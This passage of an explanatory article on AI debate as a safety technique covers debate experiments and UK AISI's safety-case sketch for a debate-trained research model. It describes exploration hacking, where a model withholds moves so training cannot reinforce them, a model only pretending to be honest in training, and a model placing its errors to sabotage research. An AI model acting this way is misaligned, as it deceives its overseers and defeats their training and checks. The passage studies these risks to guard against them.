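Kenton and colleagues tested whether the debaters were still improving by having versions of Alice play versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. They saw no clear cycles like the one in the game with two lies. This suggests that the debaters' strategies had settled, though not necessarily on the best ones.

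Neither experiment included a tree of subclaims. The mathematics judge had to rule on Alice's final answer even when Bob had found a mistake in her reasoning. Since a flawed solution can still end in the right number, the judge might have to solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues say that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Under the OpenAI rules, in which the last disputed point decides the debate, the judge would only have needed to check the mistake.

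### Answering simultaneously or in turn

Arnesen and colleagues had both debaters write their speeches for each round at the same time, whereas Kenton and colleagues let Bob read Alice's solution first. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous speeches because earlier experiments had found that judges can be biased towards the second speaker. Speaking in turn lets a debater respond immediately. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob's critique, made both the judge and Alice more accurate when they restricted the judge's reasoning to weaken it, but made no difference with the ordinary judge.

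The order matters more if the debaters choose their own answers. Suppose Alice answers first and Bob has to give a different answer. Once Alice is well trained, she will usually give the best answer. If she is right 95% of the time, a judge who always sides with the first debater will also be right 95% of the time, without reading the debate. The debaters then have little to gain from arguing well. Hiding the order from the judge would help, at least until the debaters find ways to reveal it.

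If two copies of one model answer simultaneously, they will often give the same answer and have nothing to debate. The trainer can discard the matching answers and sample again, but if he moves on to another question, he learns nothing about the questions on which both copies make the same mistake. Kenton and colleagues avoid both problems by having only Alice answer and asking whether she is right.

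Some choices have to be made in a particular order. The lottery of Li and colleagues works only if Alice commits to her answers before Bob draws. If she knew which paper he would draw, she could tell the truth about that one and lie about the others. In prover-estimator debate, Bob likewise has to state his probabilities before Alice picks a subclaim to attack.

### A safety case for a model trained by debate

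A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched one for a model that does AI research in a sealed data centre. The model works for about 12 hours and sends out a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The strategy has four steps:

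1. Choose a use in which a few mistakes can't do great harm.
2. Train the model on a debate game that rewards honesty.
3. Obtain evidence that the model hasn't avoided strategies that would have earned it more.
4. Continue the debates and the training while the model is in use.

The safety argument then depends on four claims. A better allocation of choices would help with some of them:

| Claim | Would a better allocation support it? |
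|---|---|
| Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the game | In part |
| In that equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases | Yes, except for errors that judges share |
| The error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ in use | No |
| The model can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate | Only by lowering $\varepsilon$ |

Training can reach the equilibrium only if models that play the game well exist and training finds them. A better allocation directly helps such models exist, because the fixed sampling rule gives Bob a simple strategy. UK AISI calls its own evidence that training will find them weak. Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table can be solved quickly, but debate is too large for that.

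The main worry is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain moves so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. The lottery removes this risk because Bob no longer needs counterarguments. But if Alice never tries the honest answer, she still won't discover that it earns more reward. One proposed check is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how to get robust guarantees.

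**Correct answers in equilibrium.** In the sketch, the debate has to give nearly the same answers as an infeasible procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human to judge every path. Whether it does depends heavily on who holds the intermediate choices. An obfuscated argument can defeat a challenger in the debate even though it would fail if somebody examined every branch.

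The resource-intensive procedure also has to produce correct answers. A debater might use one word in two senses in different branches, and a judge who sees each branch separately might not notice. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. UK AISI hopes that a future protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

Systematic errors by human judges are harder to deal with. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently and take a majority vote. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Training can make the problem worse, because if Alice writes the subclaims, she can learn which ones lead judges to make the mistake. Letting someone else pick the subclaim may make it harder for her to steer the debate toward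 those, but the judge will be just as likely to get them wrong if they come up.

UK AISI suggests letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. This would add another intermediate choice that needs its own enforcement, because a dishonest debater could block the question that would expose him.

More varied judges may also help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Individual people improved by 16 points, so voting added only about three points. No way of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy. In panels of similar models, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

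A model that gives honest answers in training may behave differently after training, because the questions are different or because it was only pretending to be honest. Better rules for splitting claims or picking subclaims don't prevent this. To address it, the sketch relies on step 4, in which the developers subject every answer and action to debate and regularly retrain the model on the results.

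**Harm at a low error rate.** If the model takes 10,000 actions in one run and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, it would take ten bad actions on average. That may be acceptable if sabotaging the research requires hundreds of bad actions, but not if it requires five. UK AISI assumes that the model places its errors where they do the most damage. It also requires that separate runs cannot coordinate, because otherwise their errors could add up.

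UK AISI does not think the whole argument is very strong with current techniques. The third and fourth claims fail if a single action can cause a catastrophe, because retraining the model afterwards would be too late.
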